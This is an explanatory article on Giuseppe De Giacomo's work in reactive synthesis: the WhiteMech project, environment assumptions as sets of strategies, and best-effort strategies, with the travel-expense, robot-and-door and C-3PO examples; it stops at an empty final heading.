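# Giuseppe De Giacomo on synthesis under environment assumptions and best-effort strategies

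## De Giacomo's aim and the basics of reactive synthesis

Giuseppe De Giacomo is a computer scientist at the University of Oxford who studies agents that work out their own behaviour instead of following rules an engineer wrote in advance. Such an agent might be a robot, a factory controller or a program that runs an office process. An algorithm takes descriptions of the agent's goal and environment, written in formal logic, and computes a strategy, which is a rule that gives the agent's next action whatever has happened so far. Computer scientists call this reactive synthesis. Since 2018 De Giacomo has worked with Benjamin Aminof, Aniello Murano, Sasha Rubin and others on two gaps in the classical theory: what it means for an agent to assume something about its environment, and what the agent should do when no strategy can guarantee the goal.

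De Giacomo came to Oxford from a professorship at Sapienza University of Rome. According to his University of Oxford staff page, *Giuseppe De Giacomo*, he is a fellow of AAAI, ACM and EurAI, the main American, international and European societies in his areas, and was programme chair of the conferences KR 2014 and ECAI 2020. His field lies between AI planning, which looks for courses of action that reach a goal, and formal methods, which studies how to prove that hardware and software meet their specifications. In *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, De Giacomo and Rubin (2018) describe reactive synthesis as a generalisation of one kind of planning. Much of De Giacomo's work applies techniques from formal methods to planning.

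### WhiteMech and its guarantees

From 2019 to 2025 De Giacomo held an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for a project named WhiteMech, short for "White-box Self Programming Mechanisms". According to the original objective on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, factory devices, smart buildings and business software had gained much better sensors and actuators, but hand-written rules still governed how they used them. WhiteMech aimed to develop mechanisms that program themselves to reach a goal, stay within safe limits as the world changes, and follow changing regulations. The objective also states that self-programming carries "significant risks". To address them, each mechanism was to be a "white box" that people could oversee and whose behaviour they could analyse and understand at any moment.

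De Giacomo gives the practical argument in CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an article on the project's results. Programs run into circumstances that their designers did not foresee, and paying software engineers to list every adaptation is too costly and error-prone. He thinks nobody could write such a list when the surprises come from the physical world or from people who act on considerations outside the model. WhiteMech's alternative is to run synthesis while the system is running. When something exceptional happens, the system computes a reaction and carries it out "with formal guarantees of correctness".

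Generative AI also removes the need to write solutions by hand, because it learns them. De Giacomo objects that its "black-box nature" holds back its adoption in safety-critical systems. According to the article, nobody yet knows exactly how and why such systems reach their decisions, or whether the decisions are correct for the task. A learned controller might act correctly almost every time, but an engineer would still have no argument for its correctness to check before switching it on. Synthesis provides such an argument, because the algorithm returns only strategies that provably meet the specification.

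However, the proof depends on assumptions about the world. In the project's final report, CORDIS's *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, which covers the year to April 2025, the team describes planning as program synthesis under assumptions, where the assumptions are the model of the world. If the model of a building includes no jammed doors, the proof does not cover them. The CORDIS article mentions an idea for future research in which generative AI would write the mathematical model of a space, such as a room, and WhiteMech's techniques would then carry out tasks in it. The unverified step would then be the model rather than the behaviour. This is some progress, since people can read and test a model before anything acts on it, but any error they miss would carry over into a strategy whose proof is still formally valid. De Giacomo has pursued the idea with Angelo Casciani, Andrea Marrella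 and Christoph Weinhuber in a method for generating planning models with large language models, which *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) cites.

De Giacomo calls WhiteMech a basic science project and points to citations as a sign of interest from smart factories, robotics and business process management. The team still has to move the tools from the laboratory into applications.

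His 2026 papers extend the programme to agents that are black boxes. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, April 2026) considers organisations that hand parts of a process to software agents, typically ones built on large language models. It defines a guardrail as the set of strategies that an agent may use, given the rules of the process and the agent's goal. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, July 2026) goes further and makes no assumption about how the agents decide, so an agent may use machine learning and its strategy need not be open to inspection. Working from the observable sequence of moves, the paper gives algorithms for checking that the whole system meets an objective whichever permitted strategies the agents pick, and for identifying the agent whose move broke its specification.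 WhiteMech aimed for agents that people can understand from the inside, whereas the 2026 papers analyse the specification around the agent.

### Synthesis as a game

The problem goes back to the logician Alonzo Church. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, present it as a game between an agent and its environment, where "environment" covers everything the agent does not control, other people included. Each side owns a finite set of Boolean variables, which are either true or false: X belongs to the environment and Y to the agent. In each round the environment sets the variables in X and the agent answers by setting those in Y. The rounds go on for ever, and the infinite sequence of settings that results is a trace. A finite opening stretch of a trace is a history. (In some of the papers the agent moves first, as is usual in planning.)

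The paper by De Giacomo and colleagues on business processes gives a travel-expense process as an example. A traveller submits a claim and marks it as customer-facing or internal. A customer-facing claim goes to an expense handler, who can approve it, reject it because the documents are clearly insufficient, or send it back for resubmission. An internal claim goes to a manager, who approves or denies it. If the traveller is the agent, the choice of category is the agent's variable, and the decisions of the handler and the manager belong to the environment. One trace is: submit, choose customer-facing, assessment, approval, end, with "end" repeated for ever.

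An agent strategy fixes the traveller's choice after every history. Formally it is a function

σ_ag : (2^X)⁺ → 2^Y,

where 2^X is the set of all possible settings of the environment's variables and the plus sign stands for non-empty finite sequences of them. So the function takes the environment's moves up to now and returns the agent's next move. An environment strategy is a function in the other direction,

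σ_env : (2^Y)* → 2^X,

whose input may be the empty sequence, because the environment opens the game. Once both functions are in place there is nothing left to choose, and exactly one trace results, written play(σ_ag, σ_env). An agent strategy enforces a goal φ if play(σ_ag, σ_env) satisfies φ for every environment strategy σ_env. Many authors call such a strategy a winning strategy. It has to work against the most obstructive environment imaginable, including one that behaves as if it knew the agent's strategy in advance.

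### The language of goals

To state φ, De Giacomo and his co-authors mostly use linear temporal logic, or LTL, a standard language in formal methods for properties of traces. It adds two basic operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Next p" is true at a step if p holds at the following step. "p until q" is true if q holds now or at some later step and p holds at every step before that. The other common operators are abbreviations: "eventually q" is "true until q", and "always p" means that "not p" never comes about. The expense handler's goal includes the formula

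always ((good documentation ∧ under assessment) → eventually approved),

which requires that whenever a well-documented claim is under assessment, approval comes at that step or a later one. The formula sets no deadline. An approval after a thousand rounds satisfies it as well as an immediate one does.

LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but its traces are finite, which changes what some formulas mean. "Eventually always p" means that p holds forever from some point on if the trace is infinite, but only that p holds at the last step if the trace is finite. "Next" also splits into two operators because the last step has no successor. At that step, the ordinary version is false and the weak version is true. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a winning strategy for an LTLf goal as one under which every possible play has a finite prefix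 that satisfies the goal, after which the agent may stop.

According to CORDIS, the WhiteMech team preferred finite traces partly because an agent should reason about its model, synthesise a program, run it and then be ready for another task. If the task required an infinite execution, the agent would reason only once and run the resulting program for ever. That is acceptable when a designer does the reasoning beforehand, but makes little sense when the agent does it. De Giacomo returned to this cycle of acquiring a goal, reasoning and executing in a November 2024 talk, *From Infinite to Finite Traces and Back*, where he extended some of the computational advantages of finite traces to infinite ones.

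### How a planner computes a strategy

Planning researchers study a close relative of this game under the name of fully observable nondeterministic planning, or FOND planning, in which the agent sees the complete state of the world but an action can have several outcomes that the agent does not control. A solution has to reach the goal however those outcomes fall. LTL can describe a FOND domain as well as a goal. In an example from Aminof and colleagues, a robot that moves from Room 1 ends up either still there or in Room 4:

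always ((in Room 1 ∧ Move) → next (in Room 1 ∨ in Room 4)).

De Giacomo and Rubin use a small domain adapted from a classic puzzle about shooting a turkey with a gun that may be faulty. At the start, the turkey is alive and the gun seems to work. Shooting either kills the turkey or reveals that the gun is defective. Shooting carefully with a gun known to be defective repairs it and kills the turkey. The goal is for the turkey to eventually be dead.

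The algorithm works backwards, starting with the set of states where the goal already holds. Here that is the single state with a dead turkey. It then repeatedly adds each state in which some action leads into the set whatever the environment does. It first adds the state "alive, gun known to be defective", because shooting there always succeeds. Next it adds the starting state, because both possible outcomes of shooting there are now in the set. The algorithm stops when no more states qualify. The agent can enforce the goal from exactly the states in the set, and the actions that qualified them make up a strategy, which here is to shoot, and to shoot again if the gun turns out to be faulty.

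For a richer goal, the right action may depend on what has already happened as well as on the current state of the world. The algorithm therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace step by step and tracks how much of the goal remains. It then solves the game backward as before, but on pairs of a world state and an automaton state.

### The cost

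This translation is the computationally demanding part. For an LTLf formula, the first step produces a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. The automaton accepts a trace if some series of guesses about the future turns out right. An agent has to choose its actions based only on the past, so a second step must remove the guessing, which can cause another exponential increase. Solving the game takes time linear in the number of states, but that number may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

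Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that every algorithm has some inputs on which its running time grows this way. If a procedure needs 2^(2^n) steps and a computer does a billion steps a second, an input of size 5 takes about four seconds and one of size 6 takes nearly six centuries. LTLf synthesis has the same worst case. De Giacomo and Rubin show that even the smallest plan for an LTLf goal may need doubly exponential memory, so in those cases the difficulty comes from the size of the plan as well as the search for it.

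De Giacomo and colleagues report in their paper on incremental synthesis that the doubly exponential growth is rare in practice for LTLf, and that LTLf solvers scale significantly better than LTL solvers. On infinite traces, the obstacle is the second step, because good algorithms for removing the guesses are hard to find. The doubly exponential growth is also in the size of the goal, which is typically small. De Giacomo and Rubin found that the complexity of planning is singly exponential in the size of the domain, which is typically larger. Whenever an LTL goal has an enforcing strategy, it has one that a finite-state machine can execute, so successful synthesis always produces something an engineer could build.

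### When no strategy enforces the goal

In the expense process, the traveller has no strategy that enforces "eventually approved", because the handler can find the documents clearly insufficient if the claim is customer-facing, and the manager can deny the claim if it is internal. A synthesis algorithm correctly reports "unrealizable" and returns no strategy.

But some of the traveller's strategies are better than others. Under the rules of the process, a claim with no category stays where it is, so a traveller who never chooses one will never get the money, whatever the handler and the manager do. A traveller who marks a well-documented claim as customer-facing gets the money whenever the handler approves it. Classical synthesis distinguishes strategies only by whether they enforce the goal. Neither of these does, so it gives the traveller no reason to prefer the second. Aminof, De Giacomo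 and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, write that the usual algorithms "give up" at this point. An agent in operation still has to act. It may be able to rely on an environment assumption, such as that the handler approves every well-documented claim. If that is not enough, it can look for a best-effort strategy, which is one that no other strategy strictly improves on.

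## What counts as an assumption about the environment

The traveller in the expense process may assume that the handler approves every well-documented claim. In LTL, this assumption is a formula that describes traces. But the handler reacts to the traveller, and the two produce the trace together, so it is not obvious what the traveller can infer about the handler from the formula. Planning researchers had long built assumptions into their models. They had defined particular kinds precisely but left the general notion to intuition, according to the 2019 paper by Aminof and colleagues.

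### Assumptions as sets of strategies

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies. The set contains the strategies that the agent considers possible, and the agent knows only that it will face one of them. A goal, by contrast, is the set of traces that the agent wants.

An LTL formula ε stands for the set of environment strategies that enforce it. A strategy σ_env enforces ε if play(σ_ag, σ_env) satisfies ε for every agent strategy σ_ag. An agent strategy σ_ag then enforces a goal γ under the assumption ε if

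play(σ_ag, σ_env) satisfies γ for every σ_env that enforces ε.

If ε is simply "true", every environment strategy enforces it, and the definition reduces to classical synthesis.

When the robot moves from Room 1, the assumption is that it can end up only in Room 1 or Room 4. One environment strategy that enforces this assumption always keeps the robot in Room 1, another always sends it to Room 4, and a third sends it to Room 4 on the third attempt. A strategy that would send the robot directly from Room 1 to Room 2 after some unusual series of actions does not enforce the assumption, even if the robot never tries that series. The robot can therefore rely on never going from Room 1 to Room 2 in one move. It cannot enforce "eventually in Room 4", because the assumption allows the environment strategy that keeps it in Room 1 forever.

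### The consistency condition

A formula counts as an assumption only if some environment strategy makes it true whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the set of environment strategies would be empty, and every agent strategy would enforce every goal because there would be nothing to test it against.

"The agent eventually does action a" fails this condition. If the agent can also do b, it can do b forever, and no environment strategy can prevent that. The formula is still logically consistent, because some traces contain a. But such a trace requires the agent's cooperation, and an assumption about the environment should not depend on that.

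Checking the condition is ordinary synthesis with the roles swapped, so it is 2EXPTIME-complete. Some assumptions, such as FOND domains, need no check. FOND domains always satisfy the condition because every available action has at least one outcome that the environment can choose. But the formula must release the environment from its obligations once the agent attempts an unavailable action. If the formula also required every action to be available, no environment strategy could enforce it.

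The condition is easy to break by accident. De Giacomo and colleagues impose it on the rules of a business process, but their travel-expense rules fail it if read literally. One rule moves a submitted claim to the choice of category at the next step. Another keeps every event in place when no agent acts, and a third allows only one event at a time. These three rules conflict if all the agents do nothing at the start. No environment strategy then satisfies the rules, so every agent strategy counts as achieving every goal. An exception for steps that advance by themselves would remove the conflict.

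### The trace-based reading

Researchers in verification usually treat an assumption as a restriction on traces. They look for an agent strategy that enforces the implication ε → γ, so that on every trace either the assumption ε fails or the goal γ holds. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, call this requirement very natural and say it captures the notion of correctness. It is also convenient, because any ordinary synthesis solver can take the implication as input. *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (2025) still uses this method for tasks with numerical variables, for instance under the assumption that a value never rises by more than 2 in a step.

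The best-known drawback is that the agent may satisfy the implication by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures one. In their formal example, the environment sends requests and the system must grant each one at the next step. The assumption is that the environment keeps sending requests forever but never repeats one before a grant. A system that never grants anything satisfies the implication, because after the first request the environment must either repeat the request or stop sending requests, and both break the assumption.

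The consistency condition excludes this assumption because the environment cannot enforce it against a system that withholds grants. Others had already found such a requirement useful. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, required the environment to be able to satisfy the assumption without constraining the system. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls assumptions "ensurable" if no controller strategy can falsify them. Aminof and his co-authors justify the requirement on the grounds that an assumption that fails it does not describe any environment.

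Bloem and colleagues consider the requirement rather strong, and it rules out assumptions that engineers find natural. Engineers can often rewrite these assumptions to meet it. In the request example, the designer could assume that no new request comes before the previous one is granted, and that requests keep coming if every request is eventually granted. The environment can enforce this version by waiting for each grant before it sends the next request. A system that withholds grants then fails its goal without making the assumption false.

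A consistent assumption may still be bad. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a system that must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything in the step after a "cancel" signal. No strategy enforces this, because the environment can cancel at every step. The assumption "never cancel" is consistent and makes the goal achievable, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. A better assumption requires the environment to stop cancelling at some point after a request. Chatterjee and colleagues also show that there is sometimes no unique weakest assumption that makes a goal achievable. Later work by De Giacomo and others lets an agent hold several assumptions at once.

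### How the two readings compare

If ε is consistent, any agent strategy that enforces ε → γ also enforces γ under the assumption ε. When the agent uses such a strategy against an environment strategy that enforces ε, the resulting play satisfies both ε and ε → γ, so it satisfies γ.

The converse is false, and Aminof and colleagues prove it with a game that the first round decides. The environment moves first and makes a variable f true or false. The agent answers with action a or action b. The assumption and the goal are

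ε = (f → a) and γ = (f → b).

If the environment makes f true, the agent can answer b and falsify ε. Every environment strategy that enforces ε must therefore begin by making f false. γ then holds whatever the agent does, so every agent strategy enforces γ under ε, including the one that answers a. That strategy does not enforce the implication ε → γ, because if the environment makes f true and the agent answers a, ε is true and γ is false.

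The two readings differ on the trace that begins with f and a. On the trace-based reading, the agent has to prepare for this trace because it satisfies the assumption. On the strategy-based reading, the agent does not have to, because the environment satisfied the assumption only by luck and would have broken it if the agent had played b. The 2018 paper calls an agent that synthesizes for the implication "too pessimistic". For each of its own strategies, such an agent considers every environment strategy that happens to satisfy the assumption against that strategy. This gives the environment too much power, because the environment does not know which strategy the agent has chosen.

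The pessimism has a practical advantage, though, because after a failure an engineer has a log of what happened but usually no access to the environment's strategy. If the controller enforces the implication ε → γ, a log that satisfies ε and violates γ proves that something went wrong in the controller. If the controller only enforces γ under ε, the same log may just mean that the environment's strategy was not one of those assumed.

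The choice of reading does not affect whether a solution exists. Aminof and colleagues prove that, for a consistent assumption ε, some agent strategy enforces γ under ε exactly when some agent strategy enforces ε → γ. One direction follows from the argument above. The other uses Borel determinacy, a theorem Donald Martin proved in 1975. The theorem guarantees that one of the players has a winning strategy in any infinite two-player game whose winning condition belongs to a very broad class of sets, which includes everything LTL can express.

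Now suppose that no agent strategy enforces ε → γ. The proof goes as follows:

1. By determinacy, there is a single environment strategy that enforces the negation of the implication, which is "ε and not γ", against every agent strategy.
2. That environment strategy enforces ε, so the assumption allows it.
3. It also makes γ false against every agent strategy, so no agent strategy enforces γ under ε.

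If no agent strategy guarantees the implication, then by determinacy a single environment strategy defeats them all, and so satisfies ε against every agent strategy. Without determinacy, the environment strategy could depend on the agent strategy it defeats. It might then satisfy ε only against that agent strategy, as in the game with f, a and b, and the assumption would not allow it.

The theorem also gives an algorithm for synthesis under an assumption, which is to run an ordinary solver on ε → γ and return the strategy it finds. This method is standard in verification, and it solves the strategy-based problem correctly, although it may miss some solutions. The problem is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete, like synthesis without assumptions. Solving the implication stops being an adequate substitute for the strategy-based problem only when no enforcing strategy exists. The discussion of best-effort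 strategies below shows this with an example about the robot C-3PO.

### Planning as a special case

This definition lets Aminof and colleagues treat several kinds of planning as one problem. For FOND planning, the assumption is a formula that describes the initial states and the possible effects of each action. The goal is to reach the desired state while taking only actions whose preconditions hold. An agent strategy then solves the planning problem exactly when it enforces the goal under the assumption.

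Many planners also assume fairness, which means that if the agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome follows infinitely often. Fairness is consistent with any FOND domain, because the environment can cycle through the outcomes of each action. It also lets the robot in Room 1 enforce "eventually in Room 4" with the strategy "keep moving". If the robot never got out, it would have tried to move infinitely often, so fairness would require it to reach Room 4 at some point.

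Trajectory constraints are additional LTL conditions on how the environment may behave in a domain. They must be consistent together with the domain, not just on their own. For example, an environment that controls a lamp can enforce "the lamp is eventually on". But if the domain lets the lamp come on only after the agent presses a switch, the agent can keep it off forever, so the constraint is no longer a legitimate assumption.

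For these problems, the general algorithm could take time doubly exponential in the size of the domain, because it would translate the domain into LTL and then the formula into an automaton. Aminof and colleagues instead build the domain's automaton directly, with one state for each pair of a world state and an action, plus two extra states. They translate only the additional assumption and the goal from LTL, and then combine the automata. Their algorithm runs in time singly exponential in the domain and doubly exponential in the assumption and the goal.

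The bounds are tight for the domain and the goal. The dependence on the domain is no worse than in ordinary FOND planning, where the agent only has to reach a state. For LTL goals this was new even without an additional assumption, since De Giacomo and Rubin had proved it only for LTLf. The 2019 paper left open whether the assumption alone can force a doubly exponential running time, as well as the exact complexity of fair planning with such assumptions. The fairness formula names individual states, so it can be exponentially larger than the description of the domain.

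### Finite tasks and infinite assumptions

The 2018 paper extends the definitions to LTLf. The agent decides when a finite trace ends, so an environment strategy enforces an LTLf assumption if every play that the agent ends satisfies the assumption. The equivalence with the implication still holds. But the agent's power to stop rules out many useful assumptions, as an example in *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) shows.

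A robot vacuum cleaner has to clean a living room and a bedroom, but must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. The cat might stay in a dirty room forever, so the designer assumes that it eventually leaves each room. If the assumption and the task are about the same finite trace, the robot can satisfy the implication from assumption to task by stopping after one step. The cat has then been in only one room and has not left it, so the assumption is false. The assumption would also fail the consistency condition, because the cat cannot visit both rooms if the robot stops at once.

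Camacho and colleagues therefore interpret the task over the finite trace and the assumption over the infinite one. Whether the cat leaves no longer depends on when the robot stops, and the robot has to wait. They also prove that the waiting time may have no upper limit. For example, if a signal eventually arrives and the agent must respond at that moment, the agent can wait for it, but the environment can delay the signal beyond any fixed number of steps. Without assumptions, if any strategy enforces an LTLf task, there is one that does so within a fixed number of steps. Camacho and colleagues also show that for safety assumptions, whose violations always occur within a finite trace, the implication still works on finite traces after a small change to the "next" operator.

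Infinite assumptions reintroduce the automata for infinite traces that make LTL synthesis hard in practice. Shufang Zhu, who developed several of the algorithms with De Giacomo, describes ways to reduce this difficulty. One method first tries to solve the task without the assumption. If that fails, it builds an automaton for the assumption and leaves out all the states from which the agent can already win.

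In *LTLf synthesis under environment specifications for reachability and safety properties*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) use only automata for finite traces to handle two common kinds of condition. A safety condition requires every finite prefix of the infinite trace to satisfy an LTLf formula, and a reachability condition requires some prefix to do so. The task can be a safety condition, a reachability condition or a combination of the two. The assumption can be any of these or absent, which makes twelve cases. All twelve are 2EXPTIME-complete, and the paper gives algorithms for each.

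When the assumption is a pure safety condition, the algorithm implements the strategy-based reading directly. It first solves the game from the environment's side to find the states from which the environment can keep the assumption true. It then removes the environment's moves that leave those states. The remaining moves represent exactly the environment strategies that enforce the assumption, and they give the agent a smaller game to solve. In the game with f, a and b, this pruning would remove the environment's option to make f true, and the agent could then do anything.

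Pruning does not work for reachability assumptions. An environment that must eventually do something can delay it for any finite time but not forever, and removing individual moves cannot express that. The underlying reason, as Chatterjee and colleagues had noted, is that only safety games have a most general winning strategy. So when the assumption includes a reachability condition, the 2025 algorithm reverts to solving the implication.

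## Best-effort strategies: definition, examples and computation

### Dominance

The traveller who never chooses a category and the traveller who marks the claim as customer-facing both lack a guarantee of approval. To rank such strategies, Aminof and colleagues compare them against one environment strategy at a time. An agent strategy σ₁ dominates σ₂, for a goal γ under an assumption ε, if for every σ_env that enforces ε,

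play(σ₂, σ_env) satisfies γ implies play(σ₁, σ_env) satisfies γ.

A strategy σ₁ strictly dominates a strategy σ₂ if σ₁ succeeds against every allowed environment strategy that σ₂ succeeds against, and against at least one that σ₂ fails against. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates.

Marking the claim as customer-facing strictly dominates never choosing a category. But the traveller could also mark the claim as internal. If the handler would approve the claim and the manager would deny it, only "customer-facing" succeeds. If the handler would deny it and the manager would approve it, only "internal" succeeds. Neither strategy dominates the other, so dominance gives the traveller no reason to prefer either. An assumption can provide a reason. If the claim is well documented and the handler approves all such claims, "customer-facing" always succeeds.

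Game theorists have long called this comparison weak dominance, and they call an undominated strategy admissible. Berwanger's *Admissibility in Infinite Games* (2007) extended the notion to infinitely long games. In 2009, Marco Faella argued for admissible strategies in states from which a player cannot force a win. Aminof, De Giacomo, Alessio Lomuscio and others added environment assumptions in 2020, and the 2021 paper found the exact complexity.

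An agent has no reason to use a dominated strategy. If it switches to one that strictly dominates its own, it still succeeds in every case where it would have succeeded, and in at least one more. The switch makes no difference against a perfect adversary, which defeats every strategy that is not enforcing. But many environments are not adversaries. Some are indifferent to the agent, and an assumption often allows environment strategies that never occur in reality. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time. It could handle many more as long as they do not all signal an emergency at once. Because success with the larger number cannot be guaranteed, classical synthesis allows the system to do anything in that case, including ignoring every plane.

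An engineer who knows how likely each environment reaction is could instead maximise the probability of success. Best-effort synthesis does not need these probabilities. Bloem and colleagues also point out that the probabilistic approach can produce a strategy that is optimal against a random environment but loses to an adversary, a weakness that best-effort synthesis avoids.

If some strategy enforces the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly the enforcing ones. This is because an enforcing strategy succeeds against every allowed environment strategy, so it strictly dominates any strategy that fails against at least one.

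### Winning, pending and losing histories

The definition compares a strategy with infinitely many others, which makes it hard to check directly. Berwanger's work led to a test that looks at one history at a time. Take a history that ends where the agent is about to move, and consider the allowed environment strategies that could have produced it. For a given agent strategy, the history is

- winning, if the strategy achieves the goal against all of them;
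- losing, if it achieves the goal against none of them;
- pending, if it achieves the goal against some but not all.

The value of a history is the best value that any agent strategy can attain from it. An agent strategy is best-effort if and only if it attains the value of every history consistent with it.

To see why, suppose that some strategy attains a better value than σ at a history h. Let σ′ follow that strategy from h onwards and copy σ everywhere else. Then σ and σ′ do equally well on plays that never reach h. On plays that reach h, either σ always fails and σ′ sometimes succeeds, or σ sometimes fails and σ′ never does. So σ′ strictly dominates σ.

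Conversely, suppose that σ attains the value of every history, and that some σ′ succeeds against an environment strategy that defeats σ. Consider the history at which σ and σ′ first choose different moves against that strategy. No agent strategy guarantees success from this history, because σ attains its value and still fails, so some environment strategy defeats σ′ from there. The history is not losing either, because σ′ can succeed from it, so σ also succeeds from it against some environment strategy. Combine these two environment strategies into one that lets σ succeed after its move and defeats σ′ after its own. The assumption allows this combination because each of its plays is also a play of an allowed strategy. The combined strategy defeats σ′ but not σ, so σ′ does not dominate σ.

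In the 2021 paper the environment moves first, and the formal test uses only histories made of complete rounds, so some dominated strategies pass. Suppose the goal is "x now, or else y now and x at the next step", where the environment controls x and the agent controls y. A strategy that responds to "not x" with "not y" makes the goal impossible. The test misses this mistake because the strategy could still have succeeded before the round, if the environment had made x true, and no strategy can succeed after it. Testing histories that end just after the environment's move would detect the mistake. The problem disappears if the agent moves first, as it does in De Giacomo's 2023 papers on best effort.

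The test also helps to prove that a best-effort strategy always exists. This needs proof because there could have been an endless series of ever better strategies with no best one. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, start with any strategy and look for a history at which it falls short. From that history on, they replace it with a strategy that attains the full value, then look for the next such history. If they repair shorter histories first, later repairs do not undo earlier ones, because each repair only raises a value. The strategy reached in the limit passes the test at every history.

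The existence theorem assumes that the agent either achieves its goal or does not, and that it sees everything that happens. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) shows that with numerical payoffs there may be no admissible strategy. For instance, if an agent earns more the longer it waits before stopping, but nothing if it never stops, then stopping at any given step is worse than stopping one step later. Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues (2017) found that with imperfect information, admissible strategies are guaranteed to exist only for goals that form closed sets, which means that any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "Eventually reach the exit" is not such a goal, so the theorem does not carry over to a robot with limited sensors.

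### A door that may open

The following example does not come from the literature. A robot at a start position is trying to reach a goal room. It can wait, enter a corridor or step into a pit it can never leave. The corridor ends at a closed door, with the goal room behind it. After each of the robot's moves, the environment may open the door, and an open door stays open. The robot can wait in the corridor indefinitely.

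No strategy enforces the goal, because the environment may keep the door closed forever. While the door is closed and the robot is outside the pit, the history is pending. Once the door is open, the history is winning, because the robot only has to walk through. Every history that ends in the pit is losing.

Stepping into the pit fails the test at the first history, which is pending, because the robot can then no longer reach the goal. Waiting at the start forever also fails there. It keeps the robot out of danger, but the robot never reaches the goal whatever the environment does, although another strategy could have reached it with the environment's help. A robot that goes to the corridor but does not walk through the open door gives up a guarantee of reaching the goal.

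Now suppose the robot first waits ten steps, then enters the corridor and goes through the door as soon as it is open. If the door opens during those ten steps, the robot is still certain to reach the goal. If the door is still closed after them, it may open later, and the robot will then go through. The strategy attains the value of every history, so it is best-effort. Entering the corridor at once does not dominate it, because the rules allow an environment that opens the door only for a robot that has waited ten steps.

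### C-3PO at the space port

The previous section showed that an engineer can find an enforcing strategy under an assumption ε by solving the implication ε → γ. Aminof and colleagues use a Star Wars story to show that this method does not work for finding best-effort strategies.

The droid C-3PO has to load boxes onto a cargo vessel. New boxes of various weights may arrive at every step, and C-3PO can load at most 30 kilograms per step. The space port dismantles C-3PO at the next step if the vessel has to leave before the loading is finished, or if C-3PO stops loading while boxes are waiting. Otherwise the port does not dismantle it. C-3PO's assumption ε consists of these rules and the rule that if it sees Luke Skywalker, it is rescued two steps later. Its goal γ is "not dismantled until rescued".

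C-3PO cannot enforce this goal, because it does not control the boxes, the departure time or Luke. A best-effort strategy for γ under ε keeps loading unless there are no boxes left, the vessel has to leave or C-3PO saw Luke at an earlier step. In the last case C-3PO can stop, because the rescue comes no later than the punishment. Stopping in any other situation turns a pending history into a losing one.

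Suppose an engineer asks for a best-effort strategy for ε → γ, with no restriction on the environment. Consider an environment strategy that starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If C-3PO loads nothing at the first step, the environment does nothing at the next step. This breaks the protocol, so ε is false and ε → γ is true. If C-3PO loads something, the environment announces the vessel's departure with at least 10 kilograms still on the pile and dismantles C-3PO, as the protocol requires. Then ε is true and γ is false, so ε → γ is false.

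So loading nothing succeeds against this environment strategy, while loading something does not. No strategy that loads at the first step can therefore dominate one that does not, and at least one strategy that loads nothing at that step is not strictly dominated by any other. That strategy is best-effort for the implication, but under it C-3PO is certain to be dismantled whenever boxes are waiting at the first step and the port follows its protocol.

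The problematic environment strategy does not enforce ε, since it breaks the protocol if C-3PO is idle. The strategy-based reading therefore excludes it from the comparison. The trace-based reading includes it, so a hopeless strategy can avoid elimination because it might "succeed" against a space port that the assumption rules out. An engineer therefore cannot get a best-effort strategy under an assumption by giving the implication to a best-effort solver.

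### The algorithm

The 2021 algorithm still uses the implication, but only in states where the agent can enforce it. Elsewhere, it looks for a way to succeed with the environment's help. For LTLf it works as follows:

1. Translate three formulas into deterministic automata: "not ε", "ε → γ" and "ε and γ".
2. Combine the automata into one arena, whose states record the current state of all three. The games below share this arena and differ only in which states count as a success.
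3. Solve the game for "ε → γ" against an adversarial environment. This gives a set W of states from which the agent can enforce the implication, and a strategy f that does so.
4. Solve the game for "not ε", also as a contest. The states from which the agent cannot force a violation of ε form a set V, where the environment can keep its assumption true.
5. Remove every environment move from V that some response by the agent could turn into a departure from V.
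6. On what remains, solve the game for "ε and γ" with the environment on the agent's side. This is an ordinary search for a path to success, and it gives a strategy g.
7. Return the strategy that follows f in W and g everywhere else.

Step 3 is correct because a strategy that enforces the implication also enforces the goal under the assumption, so histories that lead to W are winning. Outside W, histories from which the search in step 6 finds a path are pending, and the rest are losing. The combined strategy attains the value in all three cases. If the environment cooperates and the play enters W, the strategy switches to f, which guarantees the goal under the assumption from then on.

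Steps 4 and 5 are the pruning described earlier for safety assumptions. Without it, the search in step 6 could rely on a helpful move that no environment strategy enforcing ε would make.

In the door example, W contains the states in which the door is open. In all other states, the robot follows g. A breadth-first search finds the shortest path to success, which leads straight into the corridor. The algorithm would therefore not return the strategy that waits ten steps, even though the definition permits it.

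Faella had already solved the case without environment assumptions for a broad class of goals, also by playing a winning strategy where one exists and a cooperative strategy elsewhere. The 2021 algorithm covers this case when ε is set to "true".

### Why the cost does not rise

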